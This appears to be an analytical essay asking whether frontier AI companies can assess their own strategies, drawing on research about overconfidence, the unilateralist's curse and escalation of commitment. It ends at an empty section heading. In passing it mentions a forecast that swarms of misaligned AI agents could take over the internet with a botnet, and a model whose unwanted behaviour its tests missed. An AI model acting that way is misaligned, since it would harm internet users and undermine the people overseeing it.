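# Can frontier AI companies judge their own strategies? Overconfidence, escalation and outside checks

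## What the companies claim, and what judging a strategy would require

A frontier AI company trains AI models that are at or near the highest level of capability. Three of the best known are OpenAI, which released ChatGPT in 2022; Anthropic, which was founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021 and makes the Claude models; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. The heads of all three have said publicly that AI could do catastrophic harm. They justify building it anyway by arguing, for instance, that a careful company at the frontier can make the whole field safer, or that society needs to encounter the technology gradually. It matters a great deal whether those reasons are sound, and so far the people judging them have mostly worked for the companies.

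Psychologists and economists have long studied how well people and organisations assess themselves, and outsiders have recently begun to check AI companies' claims directly. The exact claim a company makes determines what their evidence can settle.

### Frameworks, system cards and risk reports

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic has its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. If tests show that a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon, the company must have certain safeguards in place before it goes on. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, likened these if-then commitments to a minimum viable product, the rough first version that a technology company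 releases to find out what is wrong with it. Nuclear regulators can quantify the chance of damage to a reactor core. AI has no comparable method, and Karnofsky thought that building one could take decades, so he preferred making rough commitments now to waiting for rigorous ones that would come too late. The drawback is that companies can use their freedom to revise these policies to loosen them.

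A system card gives the results of a company's tests on a particular model. In a risk report, which is broader, the company argues, with evidence, how much risk its models pose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, has sections on the contents and timing of these reports, on redaction (removing confidential material before publication) and on external review (assessment by people the company does not employ). When Anthropic announced the third version of the policy, it promised a report every three to six months, with some redactions for the public and few or none for the reviewers, according to text quoted on the website AI for Less Suffering. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect company directors, the authority to request external reviews and approve the choice of reviewers.

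Some of this reporting is now a legal duty. OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) lists laws in California, New York and Illinois that emphasise public reporting on catastrophic-risk evaluations and safety incidents. But each company still writes its own report. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz values the existing reports because they often contain things that embarrass the companies. He doubts that a legislator could specify a report that an unwilling company would find hard to game.

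### Anthropic's "Race to the Top"

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a full account of the company's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay dated 30 November 2026. He starts from the premise that the danger from AI depends on the choices of those who build and govern it. A company that chooses well can therefore lower the risk from its own models, and he thinks it can also lower the risk from other companies' models. It publishes safety techniques that others can adopt. Its practices attract good researchers, so rivals who want to hire them copy those practices. Its public analyses of risk help society oversee the industry.

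Amodei calls this the Race to the Top, and he distinguishes it from rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. His main example is recruitment. When a candidate joins because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He claims the result is less overall risk from AI "compared to what it would be if we didn't exist".

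Amodei says the strategy works better for the leading company, which can pull others upward with more force, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension, but he thinks "our track record validates the overall strategy", and he points to occasions when the company gave up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. He thinks a pause in AI development is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible to build.

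That last promise relies on the company's self-assessment as a safeguard, which works only if the company would notice that it was wrong. Mowshowitz finds no explanation in the essay of why Amodei expects it to notice. The complaint is fair, because a promise to stop on reaching a certain belief is only as reliable as the process that would produce the belief.

### OpenAI's gradual release

OpenAI's strategy is called iterative deployment. The company releases increasingly capable models one after another and learns from how each is used. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), writes that society needs to contend with "each successive level of AI capability", and that this takes time. He also says that iterative deployment is only one part of OpenAI's approach to safety, and that no lab can ensure a good future alone.

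OpenAI makes the longer argument in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive as a sudden jump. If it did, today's systems would offer little practice for handling AGI, and developers should treat them with more caution than their power seems to warrant. OpenAI at first withheld GPT-2, its 2019 text generator, for this reason. It now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, with lessons from each carrying over to the next, and concludes that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety". It allows for exceptions, such as limiting a risky model to trusted users. OpenAI also no longer decides the pace of release alone. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that the Trump administration had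 asked the company to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customers approved one by one.

The case for gradual release rests on a prediction that progress will be gradual. OpenAI openly acknowledges this, describing the release of ChatGPT as a Rorschach test in which people who expected a sudden jump saw a setback for safety and people who expected steady progress saw a chance to learn. Miles Brundage, once OpenAI's head of policy research, raised a different objection, arguing that the company's post tips it towards releasing a model unless someone has incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). He also accused OpenAI of rewriting its own history. Altman says that, in retrospect, the worry over GPT-2 was misplaced. That may be true, but the absence of harm afterwards does not establish whether caution was reasonable given what anyone knew in 2019.

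OpenAI also wants to stay at the frontier so that it can influence how AGI affects the world. In *An Alien Mind*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company sought far more computing power than it had planned because it saw no other way to have that influence. The best argument he sees for quickly training much smarter models is defence against other people's AI. Yet he also believes that no lab has solved alignment (getting an AI to do the right thing by human standards) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. OpenAI directs its research towards AI that improves itself because it believes nothing else will keep it at the frontier, but Pachocki declines to say that much faster research is right for the field as a whole. A strategy can therefore make sense for one company, given its rivals, even if that company would not choose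 it for everyone.

### Claims about models, forecasts and strategies

These documents and essays contain claims of three different kinds, and evidence bears on each in its own way.

A model claim is about one system. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) rates the company's Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. An outsider with access to the model and a well-defended test network could check that in weeks. Safety claims are harder to check. One bad failure can refute the claim that a safeguard holds, but the company will usually see it first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how, during limited internal use of a model, staff came upon unwanted behaviour that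 the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access.

Years without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is very low. Suppose a company puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% a year and a critic puts it at 5%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% on the company's estimate and about 60% on the critic's, so such a decade would favour the company's estimate by only about three to two. There is even less evidence about future systems because, as Karnofsky pointed out, there are no accidents or statistics from them to study. He thought that well-grounded answers might have to wait until AI systems that clearly pose the danger exist.

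A forecast claim is about what AI will be able to do, and when. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That window closes in September 2027. But he wrote about what a swarm could do, so the absence of such an attack will not refute him, and somebody would have to test the ability in a simulation. Some forecasts are also conditional. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei wrote in June 2026 that what he calls powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws, by which more computing power yields more capable models, hold for another year or two. If it has not arrived by the middle of 2028, he can answer that the laws did not hold.

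Anyone can usually see whether a forecast came true, but the grounds for it may not be public. Pachocki expects that the present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of their successors, and he bases this on "internal results".

A strategic claim is a company's claim that its overall course leaves the world better off than the alternatives. It is the hardest of the three to test. Amodei claims that the risk from AI is smaller in a world with Anthropic than it would be in a world that never had it. Only the first world exists, and even there people can observe only what happens, not the risk itself. Anyone testing the claim has to imagine the second world. Without Anthropic, its founders might have stayed at OpenAI and made that company more careful, or they might have lost every argument there. Its investors might have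 backed a more reckless firm. Rivals might have written their safety frameworks later or never, and governments, with no reassuring company to point to, might have stepped in sooner. The answer depends on these guesses, and no experiment can replace them.

The judgment also depends on which alternative a strategy is compared with. Amodei compares Anthropic with no Anthropic. But he notes that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead, and Mowshowitz uses this to argue that a company could raise the others' standards from second place. Anthropic might therefore be better than no Anthropic but worse than an Anthropic that stayed a step behind the leader.

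Some parts of a strategic claim can be checked, such as whether rivals took up a practice after Anthropic did, or whether one company's release led another to release sooner. But Amodei's evidence on recruitment comes from conversations that outsiders cannot examine. Mowshowitz suggests that candidates may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters to recruits. The revenue that Anthropic gave up is evidence that it will give up money for its principles, but it is little evidence of whether the field is safer on balance. To that extent, it is too strong to say that a track record "validates" the strategy.

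OpenAI's interpretation of its own experience has a similar problem. After the failures in internal use, the company wrote that the episode had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". That is partly reasonable, because limited use did expose the problem before access widened. But OpenAI could have drawn the same lesson if the trial had gone smoothly. Unless a company states beforehand what result would count against its strategy, good and bad results will both seem to support it. The trial was also internal, so it provides little evidence about whether *public* release helps society adapt.

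### Why insiders and outsiders may disagree

A company may judge its strategy acceptable while a well-informed outsider does not. The disagreement could be due to better private information, honest error, an incentive to report favourably, or different values, and each of these calls for a different remedy.

The explanation most favourable to the company is that it has private information. Its staff see training runs, failed experiments and unredacted reports, and they may know better than outsiders. If so, outsiders should move closer to the company's view once they see the same material. This is one reason why Amodei's September commitment to embedded evaluators matters, since these are outside assessors with nearly the same access as employees. Inside knowledge may not be reassuring, though, and Pachocki's seems to have made him more worried.

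Even people with all the facts and nothing to gain can overrate their own work or be too confident in their estimates. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether it rained, and can adjust. Someone who runs an AI company on a theory about how rivals will behave over ten years gets very little such feedback, so an honest error could last a long time without anyone inside the company noticing.

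Financial incentives can also distort a company's judgment. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive proposed rules for the industry, and he asked whether the industry should police itself at all. Amodei partly agrees. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reported his November essay as a warning against trusting big technology companies to regulate themselves, but the words Mowshowitz quotes say only that nobody should trust self-regulation "as a complete solution". A finding of low risk helps a company release its model, whereas a forecast of enormous power may help it raise money, and Amodei acknowledges that critics have accused Anthropic of hype. These incentives can cause sincere errors as well as lies,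 because people tend to look less hard for flaws in a belief they profit from. An outsider will often be unable to tell a sincere error from a lie.

Two people can also agree on every probability and still disagree about what to do. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he counts delay as a real harm. Someone else may hold that no company has the right to impose even a small chance of catastrophe on people who never agreed to it. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's "top" woefully inadequate, and part of that judgement is about how much safety is enough. An auditor can check whether a company's estimate of a risk is honest and careful, but whether the public should bear that risk is a separate question, on which the company has no special expertise. Altman's own principles include settling the key decisions about AI through democratic processes,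 and not by AI labs alone.

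## Experiments and surveys on overconfidence in people who run organisations

### Three mistakes under one name

Honest error is hard to observe inside an AI company, but psychologists and economists have measured it for decades in students, entrepreneurs and executives. They have often used "overconfidence" to mean different mistakes, and Moore and Healy's *The Trouble With Overconfidence* separates three. A student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three has overestimated her performance. If she thinks she came top when half the class beat her, she has overplaced herself. If she is 90% sure of claims that turn out true much less than 90% of the time, her beliefs are overprecise.

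Companies can make all three mistakes. A company overestimates itself if it thinks its safeguards work better than they do. It overplaces itself if it wrongly thinks it is more careful than its rivals, and much of the case for staying at the frontier depends on that comparison. It is overprecise if it predicts too narrow a range of dates for some AI capability.

People who make one of these mistakes do not reliably make the others. On easy tasks, people tend to underestimate their own score but believe that they beat everyone else, and on hard tasks they do the reverse. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people have limited information about their own performance and even less about other people's. Suppose a student expects to get 5 out of 10 on a quiz, finds it easy and gets 9. She is unsure how well she did, so her guess falls between her expectation and her experience, perhaps at 8.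 She knows less about the other students, so her guess for them stays closer to 5, perhaps at 7. She has underestimated her own score and still thinks she is ahead. After a very hard quiz on which she got 1, she might guess 2 for herself and 3 for the others. This explanation does not depend on vanity, because someone who reasoned perfectly from the same limited information would make the same errors. Most people in a group may therefore think they are above average without any of them reasoning badly.

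To test the theory, Moore and Healy gave 82 students 18 quizzes of ten questions each and paid them both for good scores and for accurate predictions. The students averaged 8.86 on the easy quizzes but estimated 8.64, and averaged 0.71 on the hard ones but estimated 1.50. After adjusting for real differences in score, they overrated themselves relative to others by about half a point on easy quizzes and underrated themselves by 1.36 points on hard ones. Although they saw the right answers after every round, their estimates of their own scores did not steadily improve.

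Overprecision, by contrast, appeared at every level of difficulty, and the theory does not explain why. The students' 90% ranges contained the true score only 73% of the time, and only 55% of the time when they predicted it before seeing the quiz.

Moore and Healy also apply their theory to rare dangers. Women greatly overestimate their chance of getting breast cancer, yet believe they are at less risk than other women, and smokers think much the same about lung cancer. Similarly, the heads of AI companies say that AI could be catastrophic, but think their own company is less likely than others to cause the catastrophe. They cannot all be right, although one of them may be. Each might well believe this whether or not it was true, because they know their own precautions in detail and their rivals' mostly from outside.

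### The planning fallacy and the outside view

The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to go faster and better than similar projects have gone. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, trace it to what they call the inside view, in which people treat their project as unique and base the forecast on their plan for it. Someone who takes the outside view first asks how long other people's comparable projects took and how many failed.

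Their best-known example is one of Kahneman's own projects. In 1976 he was on a team in Israel writing a school curriculum on judgment and decision making. After about a year, each member wrote down an estimate of how long the rest would take, and the answers clustered around two years. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared. The expert said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this when writing down an estimate like everyone else's. The team finished eight years later.

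In McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman calls the accuracy of that outside forecast a fluke. He claims only that a well-chosen reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison, shows roughly where the answer lies. The class is hard to choose for an AI company's strategy. Someone forecasting when a data centre will open can look at plenty of others. But to judge whether a company can make a dangerous technology safer by leading its development, a forecaster might compare it with weapons laboratories, drug companies, or firms that set out to reform an industry from within, and each comparison would give a different answer. The outside view is therefore more useful for parts of a company's plan, such as finishing a safety technique by a certain date, than for the whole strategy.

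Kahneman and Lovallo also describe an opposite bias. People who look at each gamble by itself are often too timid, because they forget that gains on some gambles will offset losses on others. A company may be right to correct for this when it picks research projects, but the correction does not apply to a gamble that could end in catastrophe, since no later win would make up for it.

### Who enters a crowded market

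In *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo used a laboratory game to study why so many new businesses fail. Each player decided, without talking to the others, whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of firms. If there was room for four, the four highest-ranked entrants shared $50 and every other entrant lost $10. With nine entrants the group broke even, and with more it lost money. The experimenters ranked players by chance in some rounds and by their scores on puzzles or trivia questions in others. Players took these tests only after all the entry decisions.

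In Camerer and Lovallo's experiment, more people entered when the ranking depended on skill, and the entrants earned less. The effect was larger when the experimenters had advertised beforehand that skill at trivia would pay. The people who came thought they were good at trivia, and they seem to have overlooked that everyone else had come for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo call this reference group neglect. The players also forecast how many others would enter, and their forecasts were accurate enough to show that they expected the crowd but thought they would beat it.

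Later work limits the finding. According to *Overconfidence*, an online chapter on behavioural economics, Don Moore and colleagues varied how hard the market looked and found too many entrants only when it looked easy, and too few when it looked hard. On this evidence, people should be put off entering frontier AI, which looks very hard. But the AI industry resembles Camerer and Lovallo's experiment in its self-selection, because people who start AI companies thinking they will be more responsible than the rest are competing with others who started theirs for the same reason.

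### Finance chiefs and the stock market

Executives' own forecasts are better evidence of whether they are overconfident than experiments with students playing for a few dollars. For *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey surveyed senior finance officers in the United States, most of them chief financial officers, every quarter from June 2001 to March 2011. They asked each respondent to predict the return over the following year on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies' shares. Respondents also gave a low figure that they thought the return had a one in ten chance of falling below, and a high figure that it had a one in ten chance of exceeding. The return should have landed between the two figures 80% of the time, but it did so only 36% of the time. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, whereas a range that covered 80% of yearly returns since 1950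 would have been about 42 points wide.

The sample holds more than 13,300 forecasts, but they cover only 40 overlapping one-year periods of a single index, so a market crash made hundreds of people wrong at once. Ben-David and colleagues allow for the overlap and get a standard error of about 8 points, so the 36% of returns that fell inside the officers' ranges is still far below the intended 80%. Even in the calmest stretch, from 2003 to 2006, the share was only 59%. Usually only 5% to 8% of the officers they approached replied, though the researchers found no sign that overprecise officers were more likely to do so. They also checked whether the respondents were simply bad with numbers, by asking how many years it would take to turn $1 into $1 million by doubling it annually. Those who did worse on this question did not give narrower ranges.

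*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up with data to 2018, found that the average forecast and the average return were both about 5%, so optimism does not explain the result either. The officers were still far too sure of each forecast, and from late 2011 onwards the return fell inside their ranges just 24% of the time. Feedback helped only a little, as they widened their next range by about two percentage points after a miss.

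Finance chiefs who gave narrow forecast ranges for the stock market also gave narrow ranges for their own companies' projects, and their companies tended to invest and borrow more. Ben-David and colleagues say they cannot tell whether overprecision caused the higher investment and borrowing, since companies inclined to take risks may hire finance chiefs who are too sure of their forecasts.

### Overconfident chief executives

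Few chief executives fill in such surveys, so the economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate inferred confidence from behaviour. A chief executive's pay often includes options to buy the company's shares at a fixed price. Chief executives with much of their wealth in one company would normally cash in some options when the share price jumps. On one widely used measure, those who could cash in but keep their options are overconfident. Earlier studies linked such executives to excessive and unprofitable mergers and to overinvestment, according to University of Toronto Mississauga's *Overconfident CEOs boost innovation, study says*.

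The best evidence in favour of overconfidence also comes from these measures. *Are Overconfident CEOs Better Innovators?* (Hirshleifer, Low and Teoh, 2010) applied them to American firms from 1993 to 2003. Firms with overconfident CEOs spent more on innovation and won more patents, and other patents cited theirs more often. They also produced more innovation per dollar of research spending. The advantage appeared only in innovative industries. Firms with overconfident CEOs did not have lower sales, profitability or market value relative to their assets. An AI company's board could reasonably take this as a reason to hire an overconfident CEO.

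The public has less reason than shareholders to welcome overconfident chief executives. Hirshleifer and colleagues also found that firms with such executives had more volatile share returns. Shareholders can tolerate that by owning many companies, so that one success makes up for several failures, but nobody can diversify away the risk of a catastrophe that affects everyone. Patents and profits also don't measure harm to outsiders, which is the main thing in dispute when a company says its strategy makes the world safer.

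Economists disagree about what the options measure captures. An executive might keep his options because he has good private information, because selling would alarm investors, or because he tolerates risk. Even if he is right that the company is undervalued, he is still classed as overconfident. Ben-David and colleagues interpret Malmendier and Tate's measure as showing that executives think themselves better than average, which is a different trait from giving ranges that are too narrow. Psychologists also have trouble separating types of overconfidence. By Moore and Healy's count, about three-quarters of studies of overestimation ask people how sure they are of each separate answer, a method that cannot distinguish overestimation from overprecision.

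None of these researchers studied AI companies, whose leaders could be more or less overconfident than the people they did study. One reason to expect less overconfidence is that an AI company has private knowledge of its own models, whereas hardly anyone can predict next year's stock market. Finance chiefs at larger firms were also slightly better calibrated than those at smaller ones. A reason to expect more overconfidence is a theory, cited by Ben-David and colleagues, that overconfident managers take big risks and so end up either at the top or out of a job. If that is right, the people running the most successful firms will be more overconfident than most.

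Overprecision is the mistake most likely to carry over to AI companies, because it appeared in both students and executives, on easy and hard questions. But it can make people too sure that AI is dangerous as well as too sure that it is safe. On this evidence, outsiders should widen the range around a company's estimate of a risk, but they would need some other reason to raise the estimate.

### The unilateralist's curse

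A group of companies can make a mistake even if none of them is overconfident. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. Each member wants the common good, estimates the step's value with random error, and acts if the estimate is above zero. The step happens if even one member acts, so it depends only on the most favourable estimate. In the same way, the winner of an auction is the bidder who valued the item most highly, and for that reason has often paid too much.

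Suppose a step is really worth −1, and each company's estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. A company will judge the step worthwhile if its error is greater than +1, so it has about a 31% chance of going ahead and a 69% chance of correctly holding back. If five companies make independent errors, the chance that all five hold back is 0.69⁵, or about 16%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 84%. The five estimates are right on average, but the highest will typically be about +1.3.

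Real AI companies' errors are unlikely to be independent, because the companies use similar methods, read the same research and hire one another's staff. Correlation measures how far errors move together, and is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The table shows how correlation changes the result for the same five companies.

| Correlation between errors | At least one company judges the step worthwhile | A majority do |
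|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 27% |
| 1 | 31% | 31% |

Correlated errors weaken the curse, because five companies that think alike amount to fewer than five independent judges, but they also make the companies' agreement less reassuring. A majority vote would cut the chance of a mistake from 84% to 17% if the companies' errors were independent, but would make no difference if their errors were identical.

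Shared optimism is a separate problem. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas note in an earlier version of the paper, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), that an optimistic bias raises the risk even when only one party can act. If all five companies overrated the step by 1 on average, each would have an even chance of going ahead. If their errors were otherwise independent, at least one would go ahead about 97% of the time.

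Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Group members could pool their information or hold a vote. If they cannot communicate, each could require a higher estimate of the step's value before acting, much as a sensible bidder bids below his own valuation. Deciding who should vote is harder, because some people who could have developed the ability to take the step chose not to, having judged it a bad idea long ago. A vote limited to those able to act would exclude them. A poll of frontier AI companies would have this flaw, since people who thought that nobody should build such systems mostly did not found companies to build them.

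Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own argument, which is that much progress came from people who ignored the majority. The leak of the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going, might never have happened if Daniel Ellsberg had deferred to his colleagues. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this as a serious concession. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may once have usefully offset too much deference to authority. Neither answer shows whether acting against the majority does more good than harm in AI, but history is a weak guide here because most past mistakes were survivable and some in AI might not be.

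One of their own examples is closer to the AI companies' situation. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might sustain an explosive chain reaction, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out he changed his mind, because he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb. He told colleagues, which set off the British project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

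The model assumes that a step has the same value whoever takes it. That is roughly true of publishing a dangerous discovery or releasing an AI model's weights (the numbers that make it work) for anyone to download, but much less clearly true of training a frontier model. Amodei defends Anthropic by arguing that it matters who leads, and a company that expects its rivals to go ahead anyway will compare its own model with theirs instead of with no model at all. If the company is right about that, the 84% does not apply to its decision. But its estimate of how much better it is than its rivals is also uncertain, and the company with the highest such estimate has the most reason to continue.

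## Why decision makers persist after bad news, and what competition adds

A company that overrates its strategy at the start could still correct itself as results come in. But people sometimes respond to evidence that their chosen course is failing by putting more into it than the evidence justifies, which is called escalation of commitment. Competition can lead people who read the evidence correctly to behave in much the same way, because they lose more by stopping when a rival carries on.

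### Staw's investment experiment

Research on escalation began with a role-playing exercise. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, Staw (1976) asked 240 business students to play a finance executive at a company whose earnings were falling. The company had $10 million of extra research money for one of two divisions, consumer products or industrial products. Some students chose the division themselves, while others read that a different executive had already chosen. All of them then saw results for the next five years. In half of the cases the chosen division had recovered and the other had got worse, and in the rest the reverse had happened. Each student then divided a further $20 million between the two divisions.

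Students who had picked a division that then did badly gave it about $13 million on average. The other three groups gave the chosen division roughly $8 million to $9.5 million. The company's figures were the same whoever had made the first choice, so Staw attributed the extra money to the students' responsibility for the failure.

But the two groups of students may also have differed in their opinions of the divisions. Those who chose consumer products presumably thought that division had better prospects, while some who inherited the choice may have preferred the other one. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey argued in *Preference-Based Escalation* (2009) that such preferences could explain the apparent effect of responsibility. Responsibility and preference would be hard to separate in an AI company, because people who doubt its strategy are less likely to join.

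Other researchers have had trouble replicating Staw's result. Singer and Singer (1986) tested only the condition that should produce the most escalation, in which people chose the division themselves and then saw it fail. They found no escalation. Some participants cut the division's money, and others split the funds about equally. FORRT, a project that tracks replications, lists two attempts to replicate *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, one with a mixed result and one that failed. In the failed attempt, 365 people put more money into whichever division was doing better, whether or not they had made the first choice. That version left out a step in which Staw's students briefly justified their choice, and defending a decision may strengthen people's attachment to it.

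The preregistered study *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), however, reports partial support for Staw. In *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action*, Martens and Orzen (2021) redesigned the experiment using economists' methods and found that people reacted differently to bad news when they had made the investment themselves and it had lost money. Responsibility probably matters in some conditions, but the effect is too fragile to assume that a particular executive is escalating.

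### Self-justification, sunk costs and saving face

Staw's own explanation was self-justification. People want to think of themselves as competent, and investing more gives their first investment another chance to turn out well. Staw's later review, *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (1981), described how this can become a cycle. After a setback, people can often hope to recoup the loss by committing more to the same course, and if that fails too, they have a larger loss to recoup.

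Another explanation is the sunk cost fallacy, in which people let money they can't recover influence a decision about the future. In 1981 two United States senators defended the unfinished Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway by arguing that stopping would waste what the government had already spent, which one of them put at $1.1 billion. But that money was gone whether or not anyone finished the canal. A related idea is that people take bigger risks to escape a loss than to make a gain of the same size, so a manager who is already behind will gamble on a recovery.

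People may also persist to save face. Reversing a decision shows others that it was a mistake, and observers seem to reward those who stay the course. In experiments with 3,888 people, observers rated decision makers who stuck with a failing course as more trustworthy than those who changed course, and entrusted them with 29% more money. This trust had some basis, since people who had escalated later returned 15% more of the money that others entrusted to them. But decision makers escalated as much in private as in public, so a wish to impress observers cannot be the whole explanation.

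The best remedy depends on which of these explanations is right. If people escalate to justify themselves, a new chief executive should judge the strategy more clearly. If they escalate because of sunk costs, a successor may make the same error, since the company has still spent the money. If they escalate to protect their reputations, publishing more about a company's decisions could make those decisions harder to reverse.

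*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) combined the results of more than 160 studies to identify conditions associated with escalation. People escalated more when they were responsible for the first decision, had already invested money or time, felt their self-image was under threat, or thought the project was nearly finished. People with more experience or more confidence in their own ability also escalated more. Identification with a close-knit group was the strongest social influence. People escalated less when they knew what else they could spend the money on, or expected to regret carrying on.

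Most of the conditions associated with escalation are present at a frontier AI company, whose leaders are experienced, confident and personally responsible for the strategy. But several of these conditions are also good reasons to continue. An experienced manager may know that projects of this kind usually recover, and a nearly finished project costs less to complete than one that has barely started. The correlation between these conditions and persistence therefore doesn't show that persisting was a mistake.

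### Telling escalation from sound persistence

Suppose a company has spent $90 million on a product, needs another $10 million to finish it, and now expects to earn only $30 million from it. The project would lose $70 million, but finishing it still makes sense because the last $10 million would bring in $30 million. If finishing would cost $40 million, the company should stop. The $90 million already spent shouldn't affect the decision in either case.

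Continuing can also have option value, the value of keeping a choice open. Once a research team disperses, its manager may be unable to reassemble it. If another year costs $5 million and has a 20% chance of producing a discovery worth $40 million, the year is worth $8 million on average, even though the project will most likely fail.

Bad news is also often noisy. Suppose a manager is 80% sure that a project is sound, in a business where sound projects have a bad quarter 30% of the time and unsound ones 60% of the time. After one bad quarter she should be 67% sure, after two 50%, and after three 33%. If the project is worth continuing whenever the chance that it is sound exceeds 40%, she should continue after the second bad quarter and stop after the third. Someone who saw only that she had continued after two bad quarters might wrongly accuse her of escalation.

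Past spending can also lead people to quit too early. The psychologist Chip Heath found in *Escalation and De-escalation of Commitment in Response to Sunk Costs* (1995) that people often set a mental budget for a project and stop when their spending reaches it, even if the next payment would bring in more than it costs. An organisation that guards only against persistence could therefore abandon good projects.

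A fair test for escalation is whether a competent newcomer, with the same information and no reputation to protect, would fund the next stage. The newcomer should count the value of finishing and of keeping options open, but ignore the embarrassment of stopping and whatever the organisation cannot recover. The test should also check how the organisation has responded to evidence. The manager in the example may continue after two bad quarters, but her confidence should fall each time, by about as much as she would have predicted beforehand. If it stays at 80% whatever happens, she is no longer responding to evidence. The same test can apply to an AI company that loosens a safety commitment. A newcomer might find the company's reasons convincing, or might see no reason except the burden of keeping the promise.

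The test works best on projects with a budget and a deadline. It is harder to apply to the claim that staying at the frontier makes the world safer, because people can disagree about what counts as bad news. If a rival releases a dangerous model, one person will conclude that setting an example has failed, and another that the careful company needs to stay ahead.

### The dollar auction and auction fever

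The newcomer test can also fail when there is a rival. In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik described an auction for a dollar bill in which the second-highest bidder also has to pay their bid but gets nothing. Bids rise in steps of five cents. Ann bids 5 cents, hoping to make 95. Ben bids 10 cents, hoping to make 90. If Ann stops now, she loses her 5 cents, so she bids 15, and the bidding continues. By the time Ann has bid 55 cents against Ben's 50, the auctioneer is sure of a profit.

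Eventually Ann has bid 95 cents and Ben bids $1.00. If Ann stops, she loses 95 cents, but if she bids $1.05 and wins, she loses only 5 cents, so she bids more than the dollar is worth. Now Ben will lose $1.00 if he stops, but only 10 cents if he bids $1.10 and wins.

Each new bid adds ten cents to what Ann will have to pay and wins her a dollar if Ben then gives up, so it is worth making whenever she thinks there is more than a 10% chance that he will stop. The calculation is the same at $5.05 as at $1.05, because what she has already bid is lost either way. Ann can therefore keep bidding indefinitely even if she ignores her sunk costs. A newcomer who took over her place and her debts would face the same choice. Her mistake was to enter the auction without an agreement with Ben or a limit she was sure to keep.

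AI companies also pay whether or not they win, because a company that buys computing power to overtake a rival cannot get its money back if the rival buys more. Pachocki's account of why OpenAI sought so much more computing power than it had planned has some of this logic. The comparison is not exact, because the second-best AI company still has products and customers and so loses less than Ben does. Unlike the dollar auction, an AI race might also harm people who are not competing in it.

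Ann and Ben reason coolly throughout, but real bidders can get carried away. Gillian Ku, Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan studied this in *Towards a Competitive Arousal Model of Decision-Making* (2005), using live and internet charity auctions of decorated fibreglass cows. Many bidders went above the limits they had set beforehand. The researchers proposed that rivalry, time pressure and an audience produce arousal that impairs judgement, known as auction fever. They also found evidence of ordinary escalation, as people who had put more into the bidding were less willing to drop out.

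Some of these bidders may have had better reasons than rivalry for going over their limits. The money went to charity, and a bidder might have learned from other bids that a cow was worth more than he had thought. A company also takes longer to decide on a billion-dollar data centre than the few minutes an auction lasts. But if rivalry does affect judgement in this way, a company will be worst at judging its strategy when a competitor is about to overtake it.

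### A race in which nobody misjudges the danger

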